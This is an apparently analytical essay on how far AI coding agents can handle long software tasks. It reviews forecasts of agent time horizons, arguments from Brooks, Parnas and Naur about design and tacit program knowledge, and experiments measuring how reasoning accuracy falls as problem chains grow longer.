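In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. By 5 March, Cotra had written in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts "already feel much too conservative", and guessed that agents would pass a time horizon of 100 hours by the end of the year.

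Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. It ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks and had often guessed how long those would take a person. The task counts are stronger evidence. Of 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. We would expect this gap if the execution view were right, since a model that solves a task on one attempt and fails on the next probably has the ability but lacks consistency.

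Cotra also argued that the length of a task may stop mattering. A month-long project, unlike an hour of debugging, can usefully be divided among several people. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could manage others and keep a project of any size moving. She doubted this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months.

Soon afterwards, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research raised his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He was most surprised by models' progress on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He had expected time horizons on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now put the ratio at about 20. An agent can write a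 set of tests for such a task and keep improving its program against them, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. In Dziri's version of the compounding formula, the tests raise c, the chance that a wrong result becomes right again. Greenblatt has since seen signs that models need less written reasoning too. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, he notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to solve hard competition mathematics without writing out any steps, while earlier models could solve only basic word problems that way.

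Greenblatt limits his claim because he thinks models have "quite bad" taste and judgement in many domains, and that these are improving much more slowly than their general ability to act as agents. In his experience, this is a major reason for poor code quality, even when the specification is very clear. Running more tests wouldn't help with the shop's cancellation rule, because the version with one table and the version with five copies both pass.

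Two explanations of why models do so well on checkable tasks give different reasons to doubt that the success will spread. The standard one, according to the forum post *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, is that reinforcement learning favours tasks on which good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart. If so, better ways of scoring design would improve design. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of Greenblatt's post thinks the bigger reason for success on the longest tasks is that they are easy to split up and delegate. The commenter expects weaker results wherever a large team of people who knew little about the project would also struggle.

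### Whether agents can replace human reviewers

In most software teams, a colleague reads each change before it joins the shared code, a practice called code review. Monperrus (June 2026) takes the case for reliable agents furthest in *The End of Code Review*, arguing that human review "is redundant and should be replaced by agent-driven verification".

Code review has four recognised aims: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge, and keeping the team aware of what is changing. Monperrus argues that agents can serve all four more cheaply. A person reads only the change, while an agent can read the whole file, its history and the tests, and then fix the problems it finds. Developers at large companies spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and a change often waits more than a day for a reply. Monperrus calls having people check code written by agents a dead end. Agents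 produce more code than people can read carefully, so reviewers start approving whatever looks right and passes the tests. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code that requires a named person to be accountable.

The paper collects existing evidence and reports no new experiment. It mainly measures ability with SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, on which the best agents went from solving under 2% to over 70% in about two years. A problem counts as solved when the fix passes the project's tests, and Chen and colleagues cite studies in which a substantial share of the successes came from weak tests or leaked answers. Fixing a reported bug is also a different job from noticing what is wrong with a change that seems to work.

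In the studies Monperrus cites, code reviewers mostly comment on style, suggest small improvements and ask what the author intended. One study at Microsoft concluded that reviews don't catch deep bugs and are mainly useful for sharing knowledge and making code easier to maintain. Monperrus reasonably infers that teams would miss few additional bugs if they dropped human review. But tests can't check maintainability or intent, so losing reviewers' comments on these would hurt a team most if agents overlooked the same problems. Monperrus replies that design documents and separate architecture reviews are the right place to protect a system's design.

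Suppose an agent adds the phone app's own cancellation check to the shop, and all the tests pass. A colleague who knows that a collection counter will open next year would ask why the rule isn't in the shared table. A reviewing agent might well find the duplicate sooner than the colleague, but it can't know about the counter unless somebody has told it. To catch missed defects, Monperrus proposes having several agents, preferably built on different models, agree on each change. Like the votes in the Hanoi puzzle, this works only if the reviewers don't all make the same mistake, and here they would all lack the same fact. The paper keeps human oversight for changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". The number of such changes depends on how much of its business knowledge the team has written down.

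## The view that models lack judgement and an understanding of the program

A reviewer who knows that the shop will open a collection counter is using knowledge that isn't in the code. Some programmers think that programming is mostly knowledge like this, and that language models don't have it. They draw on three texts by the computer scientists David Parnas, Peter Naur and Fred Brooks, all written decades before the models existed.

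The argument is roughly that good design helps when somebody changes the program, and tests of today's program can't measure that benefit because nobody knows yet what the changes will be. Designing well also takes knowledge of the business and of the program's history. People never write much of this down, so a system that learns from text and test scores will lack it.

### Deciding what to build

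In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties of software into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as a slow machine or a clumsy programming language. Essential difficulties come from the task itself, which is to work out in exact detail what data a system holds, what rules apply and how they affect each other. Brooks considered this harder than expressing the result in code. The owner of the online shop, for example, has to decide what happens to a half-packed order whatever language the programmer uses.

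If accidental difficulties take up a share a of all the work, removing them completely makes the work faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − a)

A tenfold gain would require nine-tenths of the work to be accidental, and Brooks doubted that so much accidental work was left. James Bennett, a web developer, applies this argument to language models in *Let's talk about LLMs* (April 2026). Bennett cites another of Brooks's estimates, that coding takes only a sixth of the time on a software task, so a model that wrote all the code instantly would speed up the task by a factor of only 1.2. Most of Bennett's own working time is spent finding out what people want, writing specifications, testing prototypes and reviewing.

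Bennett also cites a 2026 report by CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests for software teams. Most teams saw little or no increase in throughput, and the success rate on their main branches (the shared version of the code) fell to 70.8%, the lowest in over five years. This fits the claim that writing code was never the bottleneck. But the figures describe whole teams, and a team with weak testing habits could get the same results even with a very capable model.

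The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only to tools that speed up the writing of code. Brooks counted specification, design and testing as essential work, and an agent that writes tests and reorganises its program in response already does some of it. Bennett accepts that a tool which reduced essential difficulty would escape the limit, but doubts that current progress is leading to one. Writing code faster may also help indirectly. Brooks thought that clients can't fully specify a system until they have tried some versions of it, so he recommended quick prototypes. If an agent can build three versions of the collection counter in an afternoon, the owner can try all three.

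Brooks's warning about verification is harder to answer. He pointed out that even a perfect proof only establishes that a program meets its specification, and that much of the work is finding the mistakes in the specification. An agent that writes its own tests checks the program against its own reading of the request. If it wrongly assumed that customers may cancel at the counter, its tests will pass on a program that allows this.

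### Designing for changes that haven't come

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) shows that two working programs can differ in quality. Its example is a small indexing program that takes lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. From "red table lamp" it also makes "table lamp red" and "lamp red table", so a reader can look the line up under any of its words.

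Parnas divided this program into modules in two ways. The conventional division has one module for each step (reading, rotating, sorting and printing) and another to run them in order. In the alternative, each module hides a design decision from the others. For instance, only one module contains the code that depends on how the computer stores the lines, and the others call it to get the third letter of the second word. Parnas then went through five changes that somebody might plausibly want.

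| Change | Modules affected, divided by steps | Modules affected, divided by decisions |
|---|---|---|
| New input format | One | One |
| Stop keeping every line in memory | All | One |
| Pack the characters in memory differently | All | One |
| Store the rotations themselves, not an index to them | Three | One |
| Spread out the sorting instead of doing it all at once | At least two | One |

Parnas points out that both versions could use the same algorithms, and could even be identical once translated into a form the computer can run. They would then differ only in the text that people read and edit, so nobody could tell them apart by running tests.

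This is good support for the claim that tests can't show the benefits of a design. But project histories contain many changes like Parnas's five, so they provide evidence about which designs lasted.

Some of the changes are also predictable. Parnas lists things that a designer should hide in almost any system, including data structures, character codes and the order of processing. Advice like this has been in print for fifty years, so a model can learn it from text, but it can't learn that way that this particular shop will open a collection counter.

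Forecasting is hard for experts too. Parnas had specified the order in which the rotating module lists its lines, and later saw that this ruled out a simpler version in which the lines come out already sorted. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, notes that programmers have to design, build, test and describe any flexibility they add, and that its usefulness "depends entirely on future events". A designer can therefore prepare for too much or too little, and models might be better or worse at judging how much to prepare without lacking the ability altogether.

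Gu and colleagues believed in March 2025 that language models couldn't plan at this level. Their example is a restaurant database, where the designer must choose between a separate table for reviews and extra fields in the customer table. The extra fields are simpler but allow only one review per customer. The better choice depends on what the owner wants to do with reviews.

Their classification of software tasks helps to explain why success on hard problems says little about such choices. It rates each task on three measures:

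- Scope is how much code the task touches: one function, a self-contained unit such as a file, or a whole project.
- Logical complexity runs from simple programs that store and retrieve records up to hard competition problems and code-breaking.
- Human intervention is how much of the work a person does or directs.

Many popular coding benchmarks use tasks with the smallest scope and medium or high logical complexity. By contrast, replacing the shop's five cancellation checks with one table needs no clever algorithm but affects the whole project. Gu and colleagues think it is difficult to leave this kind of reorganisation entirely to a model, because it is often unclear how far to go. They mention a rule of thumb that programmers should merge code only once it appears three times. Applying that rule mechanically would also merge the shop's delivery-address check, which matches the others only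 by coincidence.

### Naur's theory of a program

Naur's essay makes the more radical claim that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding rather than the code. Naur calls this understanding a theory, a term borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is the way it is, and can see how best to change the program to meet a new demand.

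Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. Group A gave them the annotated code, extensive written design discussion and personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had, even though the documentation discussed them at length. Each time, group A instantly spotted the problem and suggested a simple solution within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

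Naur concluded that there are usually many ways to make a change, "all correct", but that some extend the program's theory and others are just patches. Only someone who has the theory can tell them apart. In his view, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, although it may keep running for years. This would describe a lot of old business software. Gu and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate that more than 220 billion lines of code are in use in COBOL, an early business language that fewer and fewer programmers know. Many companies keep this code because its business logic is hard to understand and mistakes in replacing it could be dangerous.

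The compiler story is an anecdote, with no comparison to a group that had worse documents or better programmers. Still, it is some evidence against the view that models only need more documentation, because group B had the relevant pages and didn't see that they applied.

Naur also argues that documents can't be enough. To fit a new demand into a program, the programmer has to notice that it resembles something the program already does. Naur thinks nobody can state the criteria for this kind of resemblance, any more than for the resemblance between two faces or two tunes, so no set of rules can replace the programmer. This is a good objection to a machine that follows explicit rules, but it has much less force against neural networks, which learn to recognise faces from examples without anyone stating the criteria.

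### Knowledge that nobody recorded

The claim that much of the relevant knowledge is unwritten covers two situations. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), an essay on how people come to trust software, distinguishes implicit context, which a reader could in principle infer, from tacit context, which nobody has documented and often nobody has consciously put into words. Gu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a programmer building an academic's website, who can assume that it needs a list of publications but has to ask whether to include the person's grades.

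The models that left out the code for saving astropy's new file format missed an implicit requirement, which a more capable model would probably infer from common practice. The collection counter is tacit knowledge as long as only the owner knows about it.

Some knowledge is missing only because programmers' usual way of saving changes doesn't record it. According to *Lore* (2026), the record of a change keeps the new code but loses the alternatives, the reasons for rejecting them and any known weaknesses. The paper proposes writing these into the message that accompanies each change, where agents can read them later. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) goes further and contradicts Naur directly, arguing that well-written prose is a very good way to convey the theory of a program. Both approaches would help the shop if a programmer had noted why unpaid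 orders once held stock. They would help less with plans the owner hasn't mentioned to anyone.

People usually fill gaps in their knowledge by asking. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software agents, participants reported that much of the knowledge an agent needs exists only in developers' heads. One explained that a person can ask a colleague why the code looks as it does, "but the model has no way to ask". Some teams had already made their agents pause when they lack knowledge, so that a developer can find the person who has it.

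Pausing works only if the agent notices the gap. *PRAXIS* (2026), a paper on supplying agents with unwritten project knowledge, describes an agent that confidently submitted a well-formed solution that failed every test. The agent hadn't recognised that it was missing knowledge of an agreement between parts of the system. *PRAXIS* therefore attaches such knowledge to the relevant parts of the code and supplies it whenever the agent touches those parts, even if the agent doesn't ask.

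### Can a model have a theory of a program?

A language model might fail to form a working picture of the program even when it has all the facts. Conrad Irwin makes this case in *Why LLMs Can't Really Build Software* (2025), a post on the blog of Zed, which makes a code editor. Irwin has interviewed many engineers and thinks the good ones repeat a loop. They form a mental model of the requirements, write code, form a mental model of what the code does, and fix whichever of the two is wrong. In Irwin's experience, language models write code well but can't keep the two mental models clear enough to compare them.

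Suppose the shop has an old test that checks that the stock count drops when a customer places an order. If the stock code is changed to lower the count at payment instead, this test fails. Whether the programmer should repair the code or rewrite the test depends on when the owner wants to reserve lamps. According to Irwin, models in this position have to guess.

Irwin gives no measurements, and the post dates from 14 August 2025, so it may not describe current models. Irwin blames three weaknesses, which the post calls "hopefully not insurmountable": models are bad at noticing missing context, they give too much weight to recent text, and they invent details. In a later post, *On programming with agents*, Zed reported that more of its team had started using agents in daily work. By August 2026, Willison (2026) could quote the programmer Paul Dix on a million lines of AI-written code running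 on millions of developers' machines. That code could be compared with an existing program in another language, so the requirements were already settled.

A stricter objection applies to any language model, however good. Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, argues that people build theories by doing the work, while models only take in the text that the work produces. On this account, a model that explains a program correctly only appears to have a theory of it.

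This describes a model's training better than it describes a coding agent. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, analysed 29,260 records of agents at work and found that about one line of code in four was a probe, which the agent ran to find something out. One agent, which had to automate the messaging service Telegram, learned by doing the work. It created a channel, printed the service's reply, found where the reply held the channel's identifier, and wrote code to extract it. However, Monperrus's definition allows knowledge to exist without anyone who knows it, so the paper doesn't settle whether the agent understands anything in Ryle's sense.

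The software engineer Sean Goedecke thinks this question matters little in practice. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, he agrees with Naur that programming is theory building, but points out that agents' logs are full of it, as an agent guesses how a system works, tests the guess and adjusts it. He accepts that agents might instead be reusing theories of similar programs from their training data, or forming small local theories that work as long as too many aren't stacked together. He thinks agents do well on ordinary applications and may struggle with truly unusual ones.

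Goedecke's account of his own work is less favourable to the agents. He rejects or sends back about 80% of what they produce because it doesn't fit his understanding of the system, and half of the rest ends up in his proposed changes. These are one engineer's rough figures for models from around GPT-5.4's generation, but the process closely resembles group A checking group B's proposals for the compiler.

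New employees also have to work out unfamiliar code, and people don't take this as evidence that they can't program. Goedecke's *In defense of not understanding your codebase* argues that on large codebases with high staff turnover nobody understands the whole, and that engineers do the best they can in their own area. It calls Naur "dead wrong" for saying that a new team can't recover a program's theory, because companies revive abandoned systems all the time. CodeUtopia's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) replies that such teams build a new mental model rather than recovering the original theory. It adds that a newcomer who knows web applications already has a fair idea of how an unfamiliar one works.

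Naur's own text allows for most of this. He says that a revived theory may differ from the original and conflict with the code, and that new programmers normally learn by working beside people who already have the theory. If a newcomer can do useful work with a rebuilt and partly wrong theory, an agent might too. But a new employee picks up the theory from colleagues over months and keeps it, while an agent, as Goedecke says, has to build its theory from scratch every time it starts. It does so in minutes, and notes from earlier sessions help a little. Goedecke expects the next big improvement to be a way for agents to keep a theory for longer.

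*Theory of Code Space* (2026) offers a way to test whether an agent has a working picture of a program without settling what a theory is. The agent explores a codebase and is asked at intervals to write out, as structured data, which parts depend on which and what rules they share. Its answers can then be compared with the true structure. The framework covers forming the picture, revising it after the code changes, and using it to do a job. The first version tested only the first of these, but Irwin's complaint is mainly about keeping the picture up to date.

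## Does accuracy fall as the chain of reasoning grows?

To find out how long a chain of facts a model can follow, researchers make up problems that a computer can check, lengthen them a little at a time, and record where the answers go wrong. Accuracy falls with length in nearly all of these experiments, but it starts to fall at two steps in one of them and after more than two thousand in another. The experiments also differ in whether the models could write out their reasoning and in what else changed as the chain grew. None of the models could run code or use any other tool.

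### From chained string operations to Apple's puzzles

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports a test of Codex, an early OpenAI code-writing model that shares its name with the company's present coding tool. The researchers took 13 simple operations on text, such as converting it to lower case or removing every third character, and strung several together in a docstring, the plain-English description at the top of a function. A version of Codex with 12 billion parameters then wrote each program in one go, without being able to run it. The share of programs that worked fell exponentially as the number of operations grew, as it would if errors compounded and every operation carried about the same risk. Codex also sometimes applied an operation to the wrong variable, especially when the docstring had many operations and variables.

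In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested whether this pattern still holds for reasoning models. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase: the Towers of Hanoi, swapping rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and River Crossing. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and each got 25 attempts at every size. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

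Accuracy fell to nearly zero past a certain size on every puzzle. In the Towers of Hanoi this happened at roughly eight disks, or 255 moves. Reasoning models handled larger puzzles than the same models without reasoning, but they eventually failed completely too. Near the point of failure they began to write less, although most had plenty of tokens left. They did no better when the prompt contained the full algorithm and they only had to carry it out.

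*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, objected that the list of moves for a large Hanoi puzzle doesn't fit within the token limit. It also pointed out that River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three has no solution, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving an impossible puzzle. When Lawsen asked four models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though there were too few trials for firm statistics.

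The objection about River Crossing was correct, and the revised Apple paper keeps only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The objection about the token limit is much weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks fits into 64,000 tokens, and most models failed well before 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Lawsen also suggests that models cut long answers short. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from where its last answer ended. The model still began to fail at about eight disks.

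The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. Gemini reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 31-move Hanoi puzzles almost perfectly and failed at an 11-move River Crossing. A simple rule gives the next move in Hanoi, while in River Crossing the solver has to search for it.

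The word "collapse" may also make the failure sound more sudden than it was. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. If its chance of error was the same on every move, its accuracy per move was 99.3%, which would get it through the 511 moves for nine disks only 3% of the time. The chart would therefore show a collapse even if accuracy per move stayed the same. It didn't always stay the same, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. The bigger puzzle made the early moves less reliable, much as in Zhao's arithmetic chains.

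### Keeping a running sum

The puzzles test both finding the right steps and carrying them out. Sinha and colleagues wanted a task that tests only whether a model can carry out the steps. Their prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. The researchers then send one word at a time, and the model adds its value to a running total and replies with the result. If "river" is worth −52, "candy" 33 and "table" 14, the correct replies to those words, in that order, are −52, −19 and −5.

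They first tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without written reasoning. The five largest almost always got the first word right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 words without a mistake.

Accuracy on each separate word also fell as the conversation went on. This could have been caused by the length of the conversation or by the model's own mistakes building up in it. To tell these apart, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if it added the new value properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

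When the history contains no errors, any decline between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from length. The smaller models declined, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. When the history contained wrong answers, the large models declined too, and more wrong answers led to a larger decline. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the next token, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

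Switching on reasoning removed this effect in Qwen3 models, which were then about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct results over likely continuations. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. The second reason has some support, because a model without reasoning also stayed accurate for longer when the researchers showed it only the most recent turns. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well, because the rechecking used up tokens and introduced new mistakes.

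The researchers then put all the words into one message and looked for the longest list that a model could add up at least 80% of the time. Models that answered immediately reached six words at most, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have 670 billion and about a trillion parameters. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the horizon-length formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error per 10,000 words.

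Numbers can be added in any order, so in principle a model could learn to add a whole list in a single pass. The researchers therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which are harder to compute in parallel. Without reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices, but with reasoning the models could multiply many more.

Real agents can go wrong in many more ways than a model adding numbers. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs on three benchmarks with more realistic tasks, looking for agents that kept repeating an early mistake. They found this in roughly 20% of failures on questions for a general assistant, 33% on simulated shopping and 48% on simulated household tasks. They warn that deciding which steps in such runs are correct is a matter of judgement.

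### Proofs in Prolog

A running sum needs only one number from the past. Software more often requires a programmer to trace connections between many separate statements. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, built a test called ProLong that comes closer to this. Prolog is a programming language in which a program consists of facts and rules, and running it means asking whether some statement follows from them. Here is a small problem in the same style:

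```prolog
h(X) :- d(X).
f(o1).
g(o4).
k(X,Y) :- m(Y,X), n(X).
b(o3).
n(o1).
d(X) :- b(X), f(X).
g(o2).
f(o4).
m(X,Y) :- g(X), h(Y).
n(o3).
b(o1).
```

The names are arbitrary. The sign `:-` means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and X and Y stand for any object. So the fourth line means that k holds for X and Y if m holds for Y and X, in that order, and n holds for X. The task is to decide whether `k(o1,o2)` follows.

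1. Put o1 for X and o2 for Y in the rule for k. We now need `m(o2,o1)` and `n(o1)`, and `n(o1)` is a fact.
2. In the rule for m, X is now o2 and Y is o1, so we need `g(o2)`, which is a fact, and `h(o1)`.
3. The rule for h asks for `d(o1)`.
4. The rule for d asks for `b(o1)` and `f(o1)`. Both are facts, so the answer is yes.

The proof is four rules deep and establishes eight statements. The query `k(o3,o4)` follows the same path to `f(o3)`, but it fails because the program lists f only for o1 and o4. ProLong's unprovable queries work the same way, with one fact altered.

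The benchmark has 2,400 questions, 200 at each even depth from 0 to 22, and half of them are provable. Only one rule can establish any given statement, so the solver never has to choose between routes. Most rules have more than one condition, so the proof is a tree, although Al-Negheimish and colleagues call it a simple chain. Its size grows much faster than its depth. A typical proof establishes about 229 statements at depth 10, 4,255 at depth 20 and 5,604 at depth 22, where the prompt is about 62,000 tokens long. An ordinary Prolog interpreter answers the largest questions in about half a second.

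The researchers gave the questions to eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026. The models could reason in writing but had no interpreter. All of them did nearly perfectly on shallow proofs, but beyond depth 10 most approached 50%, the score for guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 until depth 12, and its accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16. GPT-5.5 remained accurate until depth 16 and fell to 67% at depth 20.

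As the proofs got deeper, most models increasingly answered "unprovable". At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave that answer for 97 of the 100 provable queries. Al-Negheimish and colleagues think the models are in effect giving up. But mistakes in the reasoning would also produce more "unprovable" answers. For example, a model that forgets to swap the objects in the first step of the proof above will look for `g(o1)`, fail to find it, and conclude that the query is unprovable. A proof needs all its facts, so almost any mistake on a provable query makes a fact seem to be missing, while a mistake on an unprovable query makes it look provable only if it happens to hide the gap.

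The length of the responses suggests that the models also stopped before working through the whole proof. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth. At depth 22 that is fewer than four tokens per statement, which isn't enough to write down the proof. Most models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers accept that a higher limit might raise scores. It would help a model that wrote everything out, since 64,000 tokens allow only about 11 per statement at depth 22. But running out of tokens was the main cause of failure only for the two Qwen3.5 models.

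The models often reached correct answers for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 queries unprovable at depth 22, but named the altered fact in only 34 of them. In another 21, it attributed the failure to something that was provable. OpenAI publishes only a summary of the model's reasoning, so GPT-5.5 may have found the altered fact more often. DeepSeek, whose full reasoning is public, named the altered fact in only 11% of its correct "unprovable" answers.

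### A chain of 128 steps and a chain of two

A month after ProLong, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) reported in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* that length hardly affects the accuracy of much smaller models. They tested 16 open models with at most 27 billion parameters on chains of the form "if A then B, if B then C", with random names in place of the letters. Each model was told that the first item is true and had to say whether the last is true, false or indeterminate. With 128 links and no irrelevant text in the prompt, all seven models tuned to answer directly got all 20 questions right. Most of the nine reasoning models scored at least 95%, although one 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 70%.

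These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the right answer to every chain was "True". In the third part of the experiment, the researchers added a statement that contradicted a middle link and counted "Indeterminate" as correct. The seven direct-answer models, which had been perfect on the long chains, now scored almost zero, mostly because they kept answering "True". A model that ignored the rules and always answered "True" would get the same results. The test isn't entirely fair to the models, though, since the prompt didn't tell them to answer "Indeterminate" when statements conflict. Islam and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

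*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) found that errors can rise sharply when a chain grows by only one or two steps. Its prompts list random equalities among up to 144 variables and ask whether two of the variables are equal. For example, if a3 = a17 and a17 = a92, then a3 = a92. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong about 4% of the time when the prompt stated the equality directly, 58% of the time when one variable linked the two, and about 85% of the time when two did.

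An error rate of 85% on a yes-or-no question is far worse than guessing. The right answer for any linked pair is "yes", so the model must have been answering "no" whenever it failed to find the link. This is the same drift as in ProLong. In the 128-step chains, by contrast, a model's default answer happened to be the right one. Layout may also account for some of the gap, because Islam's chains contained only relevant links, while the equality prompts can contain hundreds of irrelevant ones.

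The reasoning models did far better on the same problem. With 144 variables, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on made errors about 1% of the time even at their worst settings. The error rate of an updated DeepSeek-R1 rose about twentyfold, from 0.04% at three links to 0.78% at seven. A fixed small risk per link would only roughly double the rate over that range. Zheng and colleagues attribute the rise to errors multiplying along the chain, which can therefore be only part of the explanation.

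Something else must therefore get harder as the path between two variables gets longer. The researchers varied the number of equalities, and the direct-answer models did worst when each variable appeared in about five, enough to connect nearly all the variables. Reasoning models did worst when each variable appeared in about one, where the paths are longest. Describing the same problem as points connected in a graph helped DeepSeek-V3.2, which fits Dziri's view that models do better on familiar forms of a problem. Stating the rules of equality in full didn't help it.

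### Answering without writing anything down

Zheng and colleagues attribute the failure of direct answers to the architecture of standard transformers. In September 2026, researchers tested how far a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could get by answering directly. Their forum post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, reports results on 37 benchmarks. The prompt told the model to begin its reply with the answer and use no scratch space, and the researchers checked that it produced no hidden reasoning.

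One benchmark tests chains of lookups in which each answer leads to the next question. GPT-6 Astra got all of these right, in chains of up to ten lookups, while GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. On causal reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 44% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. But GPT-6 Astra solved only 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which are a kind of arithmetic sudoku. Both puzzles usually require the solver to try possibilities and undo some of them.

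The researchers estimate that without written reasoning Astra has a time horizon of between 8 minutes and an hour, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is loose because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to fit a curve. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. Without these, the same method gives 2.5 hours. The scores on individual benchmarks are firmer evidence, and they show that a model's limit in a single pass can change a lot from one generation to the next.

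Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, deliberately raised the limit through training. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a solver must search ahead to know which next step is correct. If there is only one way forward, the lookahead is 1, however far away the goal is. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to pick the next step of a proof without writing anything else. The training started with short lookaheads and lengthened them each time the model reached 98% accuracy. The model eventually scored 98% on problems with lookaheads of up to 256. The same model, trained with as much computing but on the full range from the start, got stuck at about 45%.

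A model can look 256 steps ahead with far fewer than 256 layers if it joins links in parallel. Joining neighbouring pairs turns 256 links into 128, then 64, and so on, so eight rounds are enough. But progress slowed as training went on, and curves fitted to the results predict a ceiling for each model. In one model family, the predicted ceiling was 51 steps ahead at 410 million parameters and 235 at 2.8 billion. So how much of its depth a model uses depends on training, and its size seems to limit how far training can go.

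### Which part of a longer problem does the damage

A longer chain usually comes with a longer prompt, which could lower accuracy by itself. To control for this in ProLong, the researchers wrote 50 programs of depth 10 and asked four open models about statements at different depths within the same program, so the prompt stayed at about 2,600 tokens. They compared the results with those from the original test, in which the prompt grows with depth.

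| Depth | Original prompt (tokens) | Accuracy, original prompt | Accuracy, fixed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

At depth 0, the model only has to check whether one fact is in the program. Even so, lengthening the prompt from 133 tokens to about 2,600 lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. Increasing the depth from 0 to 10 at a fixed prompt length lowered it by another 17 points. Together, these two effects account for the whole decline in the original test.

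The control doesn't separate length from distraction, though, because its fixed prompt surrounds a shallow question with hundreds of irrelevant rules and facts that look just like the relevant ones. Islam and colleagues varied only the number of irrelevant rules around a four-step chain. Most of the small models they tested stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules, but several dropped to 80% or lower with 64 or 128. The answer was always "True" in this test too, so it probably understates the harm from irrelevant rules.

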